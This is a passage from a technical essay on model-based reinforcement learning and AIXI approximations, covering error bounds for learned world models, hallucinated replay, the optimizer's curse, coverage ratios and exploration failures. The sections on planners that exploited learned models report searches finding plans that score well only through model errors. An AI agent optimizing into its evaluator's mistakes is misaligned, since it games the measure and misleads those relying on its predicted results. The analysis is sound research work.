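where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return. With 100 states, a horizon of 10, a largest return of 10 and d = 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants. The square comes from the proof, which sets aside very improbable transitions because the agent seldom crosses one, and then has to treat the errors in the rest as fractions of their probabilities. This was good enough for Kearns and Singh, who only needed the number of visits to each state to grow polynomially.

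Later versions measure the error in the whole distribution over next states, which removes N from the bound. With a discount factor γ and correctly modelled rewards between 0 and 1, the standard version and Lobel and Parr's version are

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. With ε = 0.01, the standard bound is 99 and the new one is about 50. With ε = 0.02, the standard bound is 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible value, while the new one is 66. The standard proof lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step, even after all of the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr count new errors only in the probability where the model's predictions still overlap with the true distribution.

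They also show that no smaller bound is possible, using a two-state example that works like the breaking machine. In their setting the first reward depends on a state the agent is already in, so mispredicting a transition can't make the model wrong about that reward, and the errors in the example come to 0.44 out of 10 and 36.6 out of 100. They point out that a chance ε of breaking has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε), so in this worst case the model makes the agent behave as if it cared less about the future.

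All of these bounds need an ε that holds everywhere, but training only reduces an average loss. Suwandi therefore starts from the excess log loss η. If the total return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value error of a policy, relative to the ideal mixture, is at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\eta\ln 2}{2}}$$

where δ is the probability that the policy enters a branch it reaches more than c times as often as the behaviour policy did. If the two policies are the same, then c can be 1 and δ is 0. Suppose the ideal mixture already knows that the machine never breaks. The faulty model then uses 0.0145 extra bits per step, or 1.45 bits over 100 steps, and the bound is 0.71. On the original scale that allows an error of 71, about twice the actual error of 37. The bound is looser here, but it depends on something that training does reduce.

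### The guarantee for context trees

Veness and colleagues prove a bound for the learned model in MC-AIXI, which starts from neither ε nor η. They assume that the true environment is a set of suffix trees with fixed probabilities at the leaves, one tree for each bit of the percept, and that the model's context is long enough to include them. Their Theorem 2 states that for every policy π and every number of steps n,

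$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(V_\rho^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\big)^2\Big]\le 2H^3r_{\max}^2\Big[\sum_j\Gamma(T_j)+\sum_j \ell_j\, g\Big(\frac{n}{\ell_j}\Big)\Big]$$

Γ(T) is again the number of bits that encode a tree's shape, ℓ is its number of leaves, and g(z) is ½ log₂ z + 1 for z ≥ 1. The first sum in the bracket accounts for the error made while finding the right trees, and the second for the error made while learning the probabilities at their leaves. The bracket grows only logarithmically with n, so the average squared error goes to zero.

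The factor H³ has two sources. At any one time, the value error is at most the largest possible total reward, H times r_max, multiplied by the total absolute difference between the two predictions of the next H percepts. The theorem uses squared errors, so the H in this bound becomes H². The square of the total absolute difference is at most twice the KL divergence over the H steps, which is a sum of one-step divergences. The agent makes a new H-step forecast at every step, so each one-step divergence is counted in up to H overlapping forecasts, which adds the third factor of H. For example, with a horizon of 10, the prediction for step 50 is part of the forecasts made at steps 41 to 50.

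Suppose the only percept is one reward bit, 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depends on which of two levers the agent pulled. The tree has two leaves, and its shape takes 3 bits to encode. The table gives the square root of the bound on the average squared error.

| Steps of experience | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

After 1,000 steps, the bound for a horizon of 10 still allows an error of about half the largest possible reward, even though a person could learn the two probabilities quite well from far fewer pulls. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that the values converge than for estimating how quickly they converge.

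Like the classical guarantee, the theorem applies only when π is the policy the agent follows. The futures in each forecast then have the same distribution as the futures the agent meets. Veness and colleagues note that the result covers the expectimax policy under ρ. An agent that follows this policy eventually has an accurate estimate of its expected reward, but it may still undervalue a better policy that it never tries.

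### Feeding the model its own predictions

To look several steps ahead, a model has to predict what follows from its own earlier predictions, but it is trained only on real histories. If it gives some probability to a percept that can't occur, a simulated future will sometimes contain that percept, and the model then has to predict from a history unlike any in its training data.

*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) shows how severe this problem can be in a very simple game called Mini-Golf. The screen is a black-and-white image of 20 by 3 pixels. The player's only decision is when to hit a ball, which then knocks down a wall, bounces off the left edge and rolls back towards a pit with a sliding cover. The reward is 1 if the cover is in the right place when the ball arrives and 0 otherwise. The planner has to simulate a long future to find out whether a hit will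 succeed.

Talvitie's main model used context tree weighting, as MC-AIXI does. It predicted each pixel from the pixels around it in the last two images, together with the last two actions. A neighbourhood 9 pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions. With a width of 7, the input for a pixel next to the ball doesn't show whether there is a wall on the ball's other side, so the model sometimes predicts a bounce that won't happen. This adds a stray black pixel to the simulated image. The predictors for nearby pixels have never had such an input, so they make more errors, and the image soon breaks up. An agent planning with the 7-pixel model did no better than one acting at random.

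Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, takes a stored training example, replaces a recent image in the input with one sampled from the model, and keeps the real next image as the target. A model trained this way still produced the stray pixel, but it had learned that lone black pixels turn white again, so the fault was now temporary instead of permanent. The agent then played almost perfectly, although the model's one-step predictions on real data were no more accurate than before.

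In another version of the game, Talvitie added a column of blinking lights that had no effect on the ball. The model could not predict their pattern, so its simulated futures contained combinations of lights that never occur in the game. These combinations caused errors in the predictions for neighbouring pixels, the errors spread to the ball, and the planner failed, even though the model had enough information to predict everything except the lights perfectly. A mistake about an irrelevant detail does not reduce reward by itself, but it can cause later mistakes that do if the model uses that detail as an input. Hallucinated replay fixed this version too.

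A third version displayed the score at the end of each game. The model learned to predict the reward from the displayed digit, which works well on real images. But it couldn't predict the digit itself, so in simulated futures it based its reward predictions on a meaningless pattern. With hallucinated replay, it learned to use the ball's position instead.

Hallucinated replay didn't help when the model's neighbourhoods were already wide enough, and in that case, using it from the start slowed learning slightly. It also works only if the environment is deterministic, apart from simple measurement noise. Even a perfect model of a coin toss can sample tails when the real coin lands heads, and hallucinated replay would then train it to expect the consequences of heads after tails. AIXI's environments can be random, so the method doesn't fix approximations of AIXI in general.

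### Predicting the return in one step

An agent can predict its total reward directly instead of simulating futures, as Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW does. AIQI, the theoretical agent behind it, uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, which give the probability of each possible return over the next H steps. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the agent rounds them down to one of M levels. With a small probability τ, it picks a random action instead of the one with the highest expected return.

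The return from an action isn't known until H steps later, so the agent can't add it to its history straight away. Instead, the agent keeps N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and uses them in turn. By the time it uses a mixture again, that mixture's last return is known.

If the predicted distribution of returns is within total variation distance 0.01 of the truth, the expected return is off by at most 1% of its range, regardless of the horizon. For the machine that gives a reward of 1 per step, the error over 100 steps is at most 1, compared with 37 for the worst step-by-step model. But this comparison overstates AIQI's advantage, because a 100-step return is usually much harder to predict to within 0.01 than a single percept.

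Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability one, where ε is now a tolerance that the designer chooses. They note that no deterministic agent, AIXI included, has this property in general environments when ε is below 1/4. Their conditions are

$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

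For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent may act at random at most once in 1,000 steps on average, and it needs 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 mixtures. The factor 1 − γ appears because errors still accumulate, but through the agent's actions. Each slightly worse action adds to the loss, so each decision has to be much more accurate than the final guarantee. Kim and Lee tested a computable version with horizons of 2 to 12 steps and N equal to H. The proof requires N to be larger than H, so the theorem does not cover those experiments.

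The hardest condition to meet is realizability, which requires each mixture to contain the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on how the agent will act, and the agent acts on the predictions of those same mixtures. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, but a trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy the condition.

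AIQI can also misjudge actions because it doesn't model the environment. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent chose action 1 at every step, 0 if it started with action 1 but later chose something else, and 0.2 if it started with any other action. Another policy generated all the data, and after starting with action 1 it completed the sequence only 10% of the time. In the data, starting with action 1 therefore has an average return of 0.1, while starting with any other action has a return of 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and avoids action 1. An agent with an accurate model of the environment would predict that repeating action 1 earns the full reward. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from another policy's behaviour, in a case where AIXI would succeed. Predicting step by step lets errors build up, but it also lets an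 agent evaluate a plan that nobody has carried out.

### Sampling error and model error

An agent that does simulate futures, as MC-AIXI does, makes two different errors. The first part of

$$\hat V-V_\mu=(\hat V-V_\rho)+(V_\rho-V_\mu)$$

is sampling error, which arises because the search tries only some of the futures that the model allows. The second part is model error.

In the 100-step machine example, the total payment under the faulty model has a standard deviation of about 36 across simulations. The average of 100 simulations is typically within about 4 of the model's true expectation, 62.8, and the average of 10,000 is within about 0.4. More simulations bring the average closer to 62.8, but the estimate is still about 37 too low because the real total is 100.

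Even with a perfect model, the agent's reward estimates can contain sampling error. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, there is about a 78% chance that 250 simulations of that action will all miss the accident. MC-AIXI used that many simulations for a whole move in its simplest maze. More simulations reduce this error. A designer can often separate sampling error from model error by increasing the number of simulations until the estimates stop changing, then comparing them with the rewards the agent receives. For a fixed policy, a difference that remains after enough trials comes from the model. When the agent also uses the search to choose its policy, the extra simulations make it better at finding the plan whose reward the model overestimates most.

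## Why does choosing the best plan favour the model's mistakes?

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A plan's predicted reward can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and taking the maximum selects for both. The chosen plan's reward is therefore overestimated on average, even if the model's predictions are too low as often as they are too high.

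### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, all the options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. With two options, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With 10 options the excess is 1.54, and with 100 it is 2.51. The average excess grows slowly after that, and for n options it never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Choosing from five actions at each of ten steps gives about ten million fixed sequences, for which this limit is 5.7.

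Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the bias that assumes only that each estimate is right on average, so the errors don't have to be normal or independent. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's must average at least zero.

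The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate too. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures as a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. They had originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the bias seem to shrink faster than it does.

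If all the plans are equally uncertain, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if that estimate is too high. But a learned model is usually more accurate about familiar plans than unfamiliar ones. Suppose the model correctly values a familiar plan at 1, with no uncertainty, and its estimates of ten unfamiliar plans, each actually worth 0, have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten looks better than the familiar plan. With 100 unfamiliar plans, the planner will almost certainly choose a worthless one.

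Smith and Winkler correct for this by treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, which pulls the least reliable estimates back the most. AIXI's values already have this form, because ξ averages over every environment in proportion to its updated weight. If the true environment is drawn from the prior, AIXI's expected reward for its chosen plan is right on average. Replacing ξ with ρ introduces the curse, because ρ's values differ from ξ's. Correcting ρ the same way would require knowing how large its errors are likely to be for each plan, and Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from.

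### A maximum at every step

Expectimax takes a maximum at every future step, and each maximum adds to the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the same problem in decision trees that alternate choices with chance events. Estimating the payoffs, picking the option with the higher estimate at each choice and averaging over the chance events overstates the value of the whole tree.

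Suppose the agent has ten equally good actions at each step, and the model's prediction of each immediate reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. At the last step, the model overrates the best-looking action by 0.0154 on average. Every action at the previous step leads to such an overrated choice, and picking the best-looking of those ten actions adds at least another 0.0154. Over ten steps, the agent overestimates its total reward by at least 0.154 on average. For a plan fixed in advance, the total error averages zero and is typically no larger than about 0.03 in either direction.

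Averaging over percepts doesn't remove this bias, because taking the maximum over actions makes the expected error positive on every branch. Averaging only cancels errors that are high on some branches and low on others.

Correlated errors weaken the effect. In an example from Smith and Winkler, an analyst compares two equally good options and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chance that the higher estimate is too high is 75%. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and there is no bias. More generally, if the errors are normal and every pair has correlation r, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

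A learned model's errors are often correlated across plans, because one network makes all the predictions and many plans share their first steps. Errors shared equally by every plan leave the ranking unchanged, so the errors that distort it are those specific to a few plans. These are most likely where the model has had little data.

### The coverage ratio

Training doesn't reduce errors equally everywhere. The excess log loss η counts a prediction error in proportion to how often the behaviour policy β reached that history and took that action. The planner then chooses which histories and actions come up, and it may choose ones that β seldom or never tried. Suwandi measures this mismatch with the coverage ratio,

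$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{h,a}\frac{\text{probability that }\pi\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}{\text{probability that }\beta\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}$$

with both probabilities computed under the ideal mixture ξ. If β took an action in one episode out of 100 and the new policy always takes it, κ is 100. If β never took it, κ is infinite.

The KL divergence between ξ and ρ over an episode is a sum of one-step divergences, each weighted by the probability of getting there. Switching from β to π raises each weight by a factor of at most κ, so the divergence under π is at most κη. The standard inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance turns this into a limit on the value error of one policy. The agent's loss depends on the errors for two policies, the best one under ξ, written π*, and the one the planner picks, written π̂. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the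 planner finds the exact maximum under ρ,

$$V_\xi^{\pi^*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\eta\ln 2}{2}}\,\Big(\sqrt{\kappa_{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{\kappa_{\hat\pi}}\Big)$$

For η = 0.0001 bits, the loss is at most 0.012 if both ratios are 1, and at most 0.12 if both are 100. The bound holds for a policy chosen by optimising ρ, but it doesn't limit how large that policy's κ can be.

A single untried action makes κ, and therefore the first bound, infinite, even if the agent will almost never take it. Suwandi's bound from the previous section stays finite because branches where the ratio exceeds c add only the probability δ of entering them. Each of the two policies contributes δ + √(cη ln 2 / 2) to the bound. Suppose both policies have a 1% chance of entering a branch that β never visited, and everywhere else their ratios are at most 10. With η = 0.0001 and c = 10, each contributes 0.029, so the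 loss is at most about 0.057.

The probability δ counts once per episode, however long the agent stays in the bad branch, because the total return is at most 1. No better treatment is possible in general. If a policy takes an untried action with probability q, and that action gives a reward of 1 where the model predicts 0, the value error is exactly q even though η is zero. In practice, one can't calculate δ from a dataset alone because it depends on the ideal mixture.

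### When the best policy has a clear lead

If κ is the largest ratio among all the policies under consideration, the loss is at most √(2κη ln 2). Suppose the planner chooses from a finite set of policies, and the best value exceeds every lower value by at least Δ. A wrong choice then loses at least Δ, so the planner must choose a best policy if the bound is smaller than Δ. With κη = 0.001, the bound is 0.037, so a Δ of 0.04 is enough.

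Suwandi also writes the bound for this case as

$$V_\xi^{\pi^*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2\kappa\eta\ln 2}{\Delta}$$

which falls in proportion to η instead of its square root. However, this is smaller than the square-root bound only when the lead already rules out any loss.

No such lead exists if the agent may randomise, because mixing the best policy with a little of a worse one gives a policy that is only slightly worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that in finite Markov environments with randomised policies, almost every imperfect model ranks some policy above another that is in fact better. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies have the same value. The result also holds when only policies close to optimal are considered.

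Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when a model can't reverse a difference larger than a given tolerance. If each step's prediction is within total variation distance ε of the truth and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\varepsilon}}$$

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. With ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 in total reward, planning is safe in this sense up to about ten steps. Planning 100 steps ahead would require an ε of about 0.00001.

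### A low training loss and a bad choice

Suwandi's examples show how badly a planner can do with a model that looks excellent on its training data.

In one of them, the agent acts once. A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the model predicts this correctly. An exploratory action gives the same reward with probability 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1. The behaviour policy always took the safe action, so the training data contain no examples of the exploratory action and η is exactly zero. The planner chooses the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward, out of a maximum of 1. The coverage ratio is 1 for the policy it picked and infinite for the better policy.

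The model in this example is too pessimistic about the untried action, so the agent avoids it. Swapping the two probabilities would make the model too optimistic, so the agent would choose the exploratory action and again lose 0.4.

Even when the training data cover both actions, the loss of reward can be much larger than η. Suppose the safe action again yields a reward with probability 0.5, while a risky action yields one with probability 0.4 but the model predicts 0.6. If the behaviour policy took the risky action 10% of the time, the excess log loss is 0.0117 bits, yet the planner takes the risky action and loses 0.1 in expected reward. If the true and predicted probabilities are instead 0.49 and 0.51, the excess log loss falls by a factor of about 100, to 0.000115 bits, but the loss of reward falls only by a factor of 10, to 0.01. The square root in the bound is therefore unavoidable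 when the two actions are nearly tied.

In a third example, the agent takes L actions, each 0 or 1, and receives a single reward at the end. Every string of actions pays with probability 1/2 except the one made entirely of zeros, which pays with probability 1/4. The model is right about all the others but predicts 3/4 for the all-zeros string. If the behaviour policy chose its actions by flipping a fair coin, it produced this string with probability 2^−L, and

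$$\eta=2^{-L}\cdot\tfrac12\log_2 3$$

For L = 10, the excess log loss is only about 0.0008 bits per episode, but the planner searches all 1,024 strings, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and loses 1/4. For L = 20, η is about a thousandth as large, but the planner still loses 1/4 because the coverage ratio, 2^L, rises by exactly enough to offset the fall in η.

"Always take action 0" is about the simplest plan to describe, but a randomly acting agent almost never carries it out. A dataset of 100 such episodes would have a 9% chance of containing it. A prior that favours simple descriptions therefore doesn't ensure that the data cover simple plans.

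### Rare environments and rare actions

The coverage ratio applies to averages over all the environments in the mixture. For a predictor that takes no actions, Li and Teng showed that the squared prediction error due to the approximation can be up to 1/w times as large in a single environment with a small prior weight w. An agent that acts may face both problems at once if it takes a rarely tried action in an environment with a small prior weight.

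Suwandi works out exactly when the two penalties multiply. For a prediction after history h and action a, the multiplier is

$$\frac{\text{probability that }\pi\text{ reaches }h,a}{\text{probability that }\beta\text{ reaches }h,a}\;\times\;\frac{\text{weight of the true environment after }h}{\text{its prior weight }w}$$

The first factor is the policy's coverage of that history and action. The second measures how much the history reveals about which environment the agent is in. It is 1 if the history is equally likely in every environment, because the weight hasn't changed, and 1/w if the history identifies the environment with certainty. The largest product of the two factors, over all the histories and actions that the agent meets, replaces 1/w in Li and Teng's bound.

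Suppose there are two environments, and the true one has a prior weight of 0.01. In the first round, the agent takes either its usual action or a rare one, which β took in 1% of episodes. The percept in the second round reveals which environment the agent is in, and the percept in the third is a fair coin flip. The table shows how often training episodes reached each of three points, and how much more often an agent in the true environment reaches that point if its policy leads there.

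| Point at which the model predicts | Share of training episodes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| After the usual action and the revealing percept | 0.0099 | 101 |
| After the rare action, before the revealing percept | 0.01 | 100 |
| After the rare action and the revealing percept | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The two events can happen in either order, provided both come before the prediction. If the model is wrong only at the last of these points, where it predicts 0.75 instead of 0.5, the excess log loss is about 0.00002 bits. The squared error in the rare environment, however, is 0.125 in every episode that starts with the rare action.

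With the universal mixture, the combined penalty can reach the order of κη · 2^K(μ) in infinitely many computable environments. Suwandi proves this by adding actions to Li and Teng's construction, in which an environment prints a long, incompressible string and then only zeros. Both policies take the usual action until the string is complete. The new policy then takes the rare action forever, while the behaviour policy does so with probability 1/κ. The model matches the mixture everywhere except along the rare branch, where it assigns each zero probability 1/2 until it has used up its allowance η.

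The earlier example, with η = 0.001 and an opening string of probability 2⁻²⁰, allowed about 1,000 spoiled predictions. With κ = 100, training reaches each of them a hundredth as often, so the model can spoil about 105,000. The total squared error rises from 524 to about 52,000. Reaching that total takes an episode of more than 100,000 steps, because each spoiled prediction takes one step and adds 1/2 to the error.

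The excess squared error, averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, is at most κη ln 2, which doesn't depend on how rare each environment is. The penalty for rare actions remains, so adding more kinds of task to the training data doesn't solve the whole problem if the same behaviour policy collects all the data. If the collector instead follows a particular policy throughout a share g of the episodes, that policy's coverage ratio is at most 1/g.

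### Planners that exploited a learned model

Recent experiments with robot and navigation tasks show how often ordinary planners find such mistakes. The experiments use latent world models, which predict features of future camera images. The planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the features of a goal image. The distance between the two is the predicted cost, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward.

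In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method (CEM), a widely used search procedure. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the distribution's mean as its plan. The researchers also executed the plan the search had reached after each earlier round.

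On 148 problems in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan at round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the search was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

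The researchers traced the problem to the training data. In the camera images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and the search found plans that exploited the conflict with very large actions. After further training on corrected positions, planning with the model succeeded 82% of the time, and the share of solved problems that the search later lost fell to 5%.

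Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped less, raising success from 39% to 52%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside that range, and the limit left the share of lost problems at 16%. Actions within the range can still form a combination that the model mispredicts.

The effect was large in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, which lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%. Planning again from a new observation also helped. On the two-room task, stopping each search after ten rounds and allowing a second plan gave a success rate of 88%.

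The way a planner turns its candidates into a plan also matters. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared CEM, which executes an average of good candidates, with NG, which executes the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost. Both planners used the same model and held each decision for five actions. The table gives results for 24 problems in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block.

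| What the agent executes | Problems solved | Median predicted cost | Median cost reached | Moves outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of good candidates (CEM) | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Single best-scored candidate (NG) | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

This fits the optimizer's curse, since averaging cancels errors peculiar to one candidate. But the two planners also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

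Results from the same study give a reason not to blame every failure on the model. When Yin and colleagues changed only how CEM samples its actions, failures across three world models fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 74 of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same models and the same amount of search. On the block-pushing task, CEM's plans had already stayed within the training range, so the improvement there probably came from finding good plans that the old search had missed.

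*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports optimistic errors in world models. In the video game Pong, a model called DIAMOND overestimated the score by 0.6 points on average after 100 steps and by 23.9 points after 2,000. In one episode, it wrongly predicted that the ball would get past the opponent and score a point. On the cube task, another model predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that failed. Selecting the best plan would produce such one-sided errors, but a model can also be optimistic for other reasons, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

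Only a few of the model's errors mattered in Pong. In the 14 episodes where the model went wrong within 100 steps, replacing an average of 2.7 of its transitions with real ones was enough to make it predict the true outcome. Li and colleagues chose which transitions to replace by their effect on the score. Choosing those where the predicted image was least accurate took an average of 6.0 replacements.

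Other studies found little or no sign of exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner that looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step had a small gap between predicted and actual returns, though the test covered one task and three training runs. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that only sample. With a horizon of 10, all the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19, so following gradients did not appear to lead more directly to the model's mistakes. Much of the overestimate probably came from the estimate of rewards beyond the horizon, which the researchers had trained to be high.

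### How far the worst cases describe trained networks

Suwandi says explicitly that the bounds do not explain how any trained network behaves. They show what a given η and κ allow, and the examples use models with errors placed exactly where the planner will look. A real network trained on the other 1,023 strings of ten actions might well predict 1/2 for the missing one too. That prediction would still be wrong, but the planner would face a tie instead of strongly preferring the worst string.

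The coverage ratio also doesn't account for generalisation. It treats every full history as distinct, and in long episodes almost every full history is new. But a network may predict well on a history it wasn't trained on if it has learned from similar ones. We can't simply compute the ratio on a compressed summary of the history, because two histories with the same summary may lead to different futures.

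The errors in the two-room task, however, came from an unnoticed fault in the data, and the search reached them in about half of the problems it had solved. When a search evaluates 9,000 candidates per plan, a few errors in the model are enough to mislead it if they make a bad candidate score higher than every good one.

Suwandi proposes using small artificial worlds, with a finite list of environments, to test how close trained networks come to the worst cases. In these worlds, a researcher can compute the ideal mixture, the coverage ratios and the value of every policy exactly, then compare them with what a network has learned. The experiments could measure where a network's errors remain after training and how often a planner finds them, but a finite list can't establish the answer for the universal mixture.

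## Does further experience correct the model?

As an agent acts, it collects data that improve the model's predictions about the course of action it is following. These data may not improve the model's predictions about actions the agent avoids. If the agent avoids an action because the model undervalues it, the mistake can last forever.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Suppose the agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture ξ that includes the true environment μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any policy π the agent follows,

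$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability one as the history grows. The classical guarantee covers predictions of the next percept, whereas this result covers the total reward over the whole discounted future. It rests on the same lower bound on ξ, which forces the two distributions over entire futures together as the history grows, and the values with them.

A weaker form of this guarantee holds for some other predictors. One is the speed prior, which divides each program's weight by its running time. Its average value error goes to zero over time in any environment whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, provided the agent's effective horizon (the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted reward) stays bounded.

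The guarantee doesn't extend to policies the agent isn't following. Suppose the left lever always gives 0.6, and the right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent puts a weight of 0.1 on the environment where the right lever gives 1, and it plans over ten steps. Pulling left throughout is worth 6. Pulling right once and then acting on the result is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 × 0.6 = 5.86, so the agent pulls left. Both environments give 0.6 for the left lever, so this reward doesn't change the weights, and the agent faces the same choice at the next step. If the right lever gives 1, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could at every step, even though it predicts its own reward correctly.

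In this example, the mixture contains the true environment, and both the updating and the planning are exact. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI explores only when it expects this to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about the environment. But how much certainty is enough depends on the horizon. With a horizon of 14 steps or more, the same agent with the same weights would try the right lever.

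### Exact AIXI stops exploring too soon

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI has this problem with every universal prior, and called it the "good enough effect". The thesis gives a short proof by contradiction.

Suppose the true environment is deterministic, with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that starts a stretch of zero reward lasting nearly all of the agent's discounted future. If AIXI took the exploratory action infinitely often, then by the convergence result its expected reward at those moments would approach the true value, which is close to zero. But because the environment is deterministic, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The safe action gives 1/2 in that environment, so AIXI's best expected reward is always at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop taking the exploratory action.

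A second environment is identical up to that step, but afterward the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts and takes the same actions as in the first environment, so it keeps receiving 1/2 when it could receive 1. Both environments are computable and have positive weight in the mixture.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran approximate Bayesian agents in mazes like the robot's, where some tiles dispense rewards but look empty. The agents planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations per move. In a 10×10 maze, they effectively stopped exploring around step 150. In a 20×20 maze, one agent explored much of the area, then settled at a poor dispenser without finding a better one.

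The model class strongly affected how much the agents explored. An agent that knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location stayed at the dispenser once it found it. An agent that was uncertain about every tile explored more and earned significantly more reward. It kept exploring because a better dispenser might have been elsewhere. These runs illustrate Orseau's effect but do not isolate it, because a planner that looks only six steps ahead also undervalues long trips.

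### A prior that rules out experiments

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. They start with any computable policy π, however poor, and any universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The "dogmatic" mixture is

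$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small ε. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Once normalised, the share of ν is 1/(1 + ε) and the share of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). These shares never change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ make identical predictions along that path.

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and π always pulls a lever worth 0.1. Under ξ, switching to another lever would be worth 1.

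| Choice | Value under ν (share 0.9901) | Value under ξ (share 0.0099) | Value under the dogmatic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling the first lever | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch to the other lever | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The agent keeps pulling the first lever, and the numbers in the table are unchanged after a million pulls. It would switch only if the expected reward from π fell to about 0.01. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the same construction can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

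The dogmatic prior is close to an ordinary universal prior, which weakens the objection that nobody would choose it. Each universal prior is defined by a universal machine, and Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A 7-bit change of machine can add only a limited number of prediction errors, but its effect on AIXI's behavior has no similar limit, because it can determine whether AIXI ever tries the second lever.

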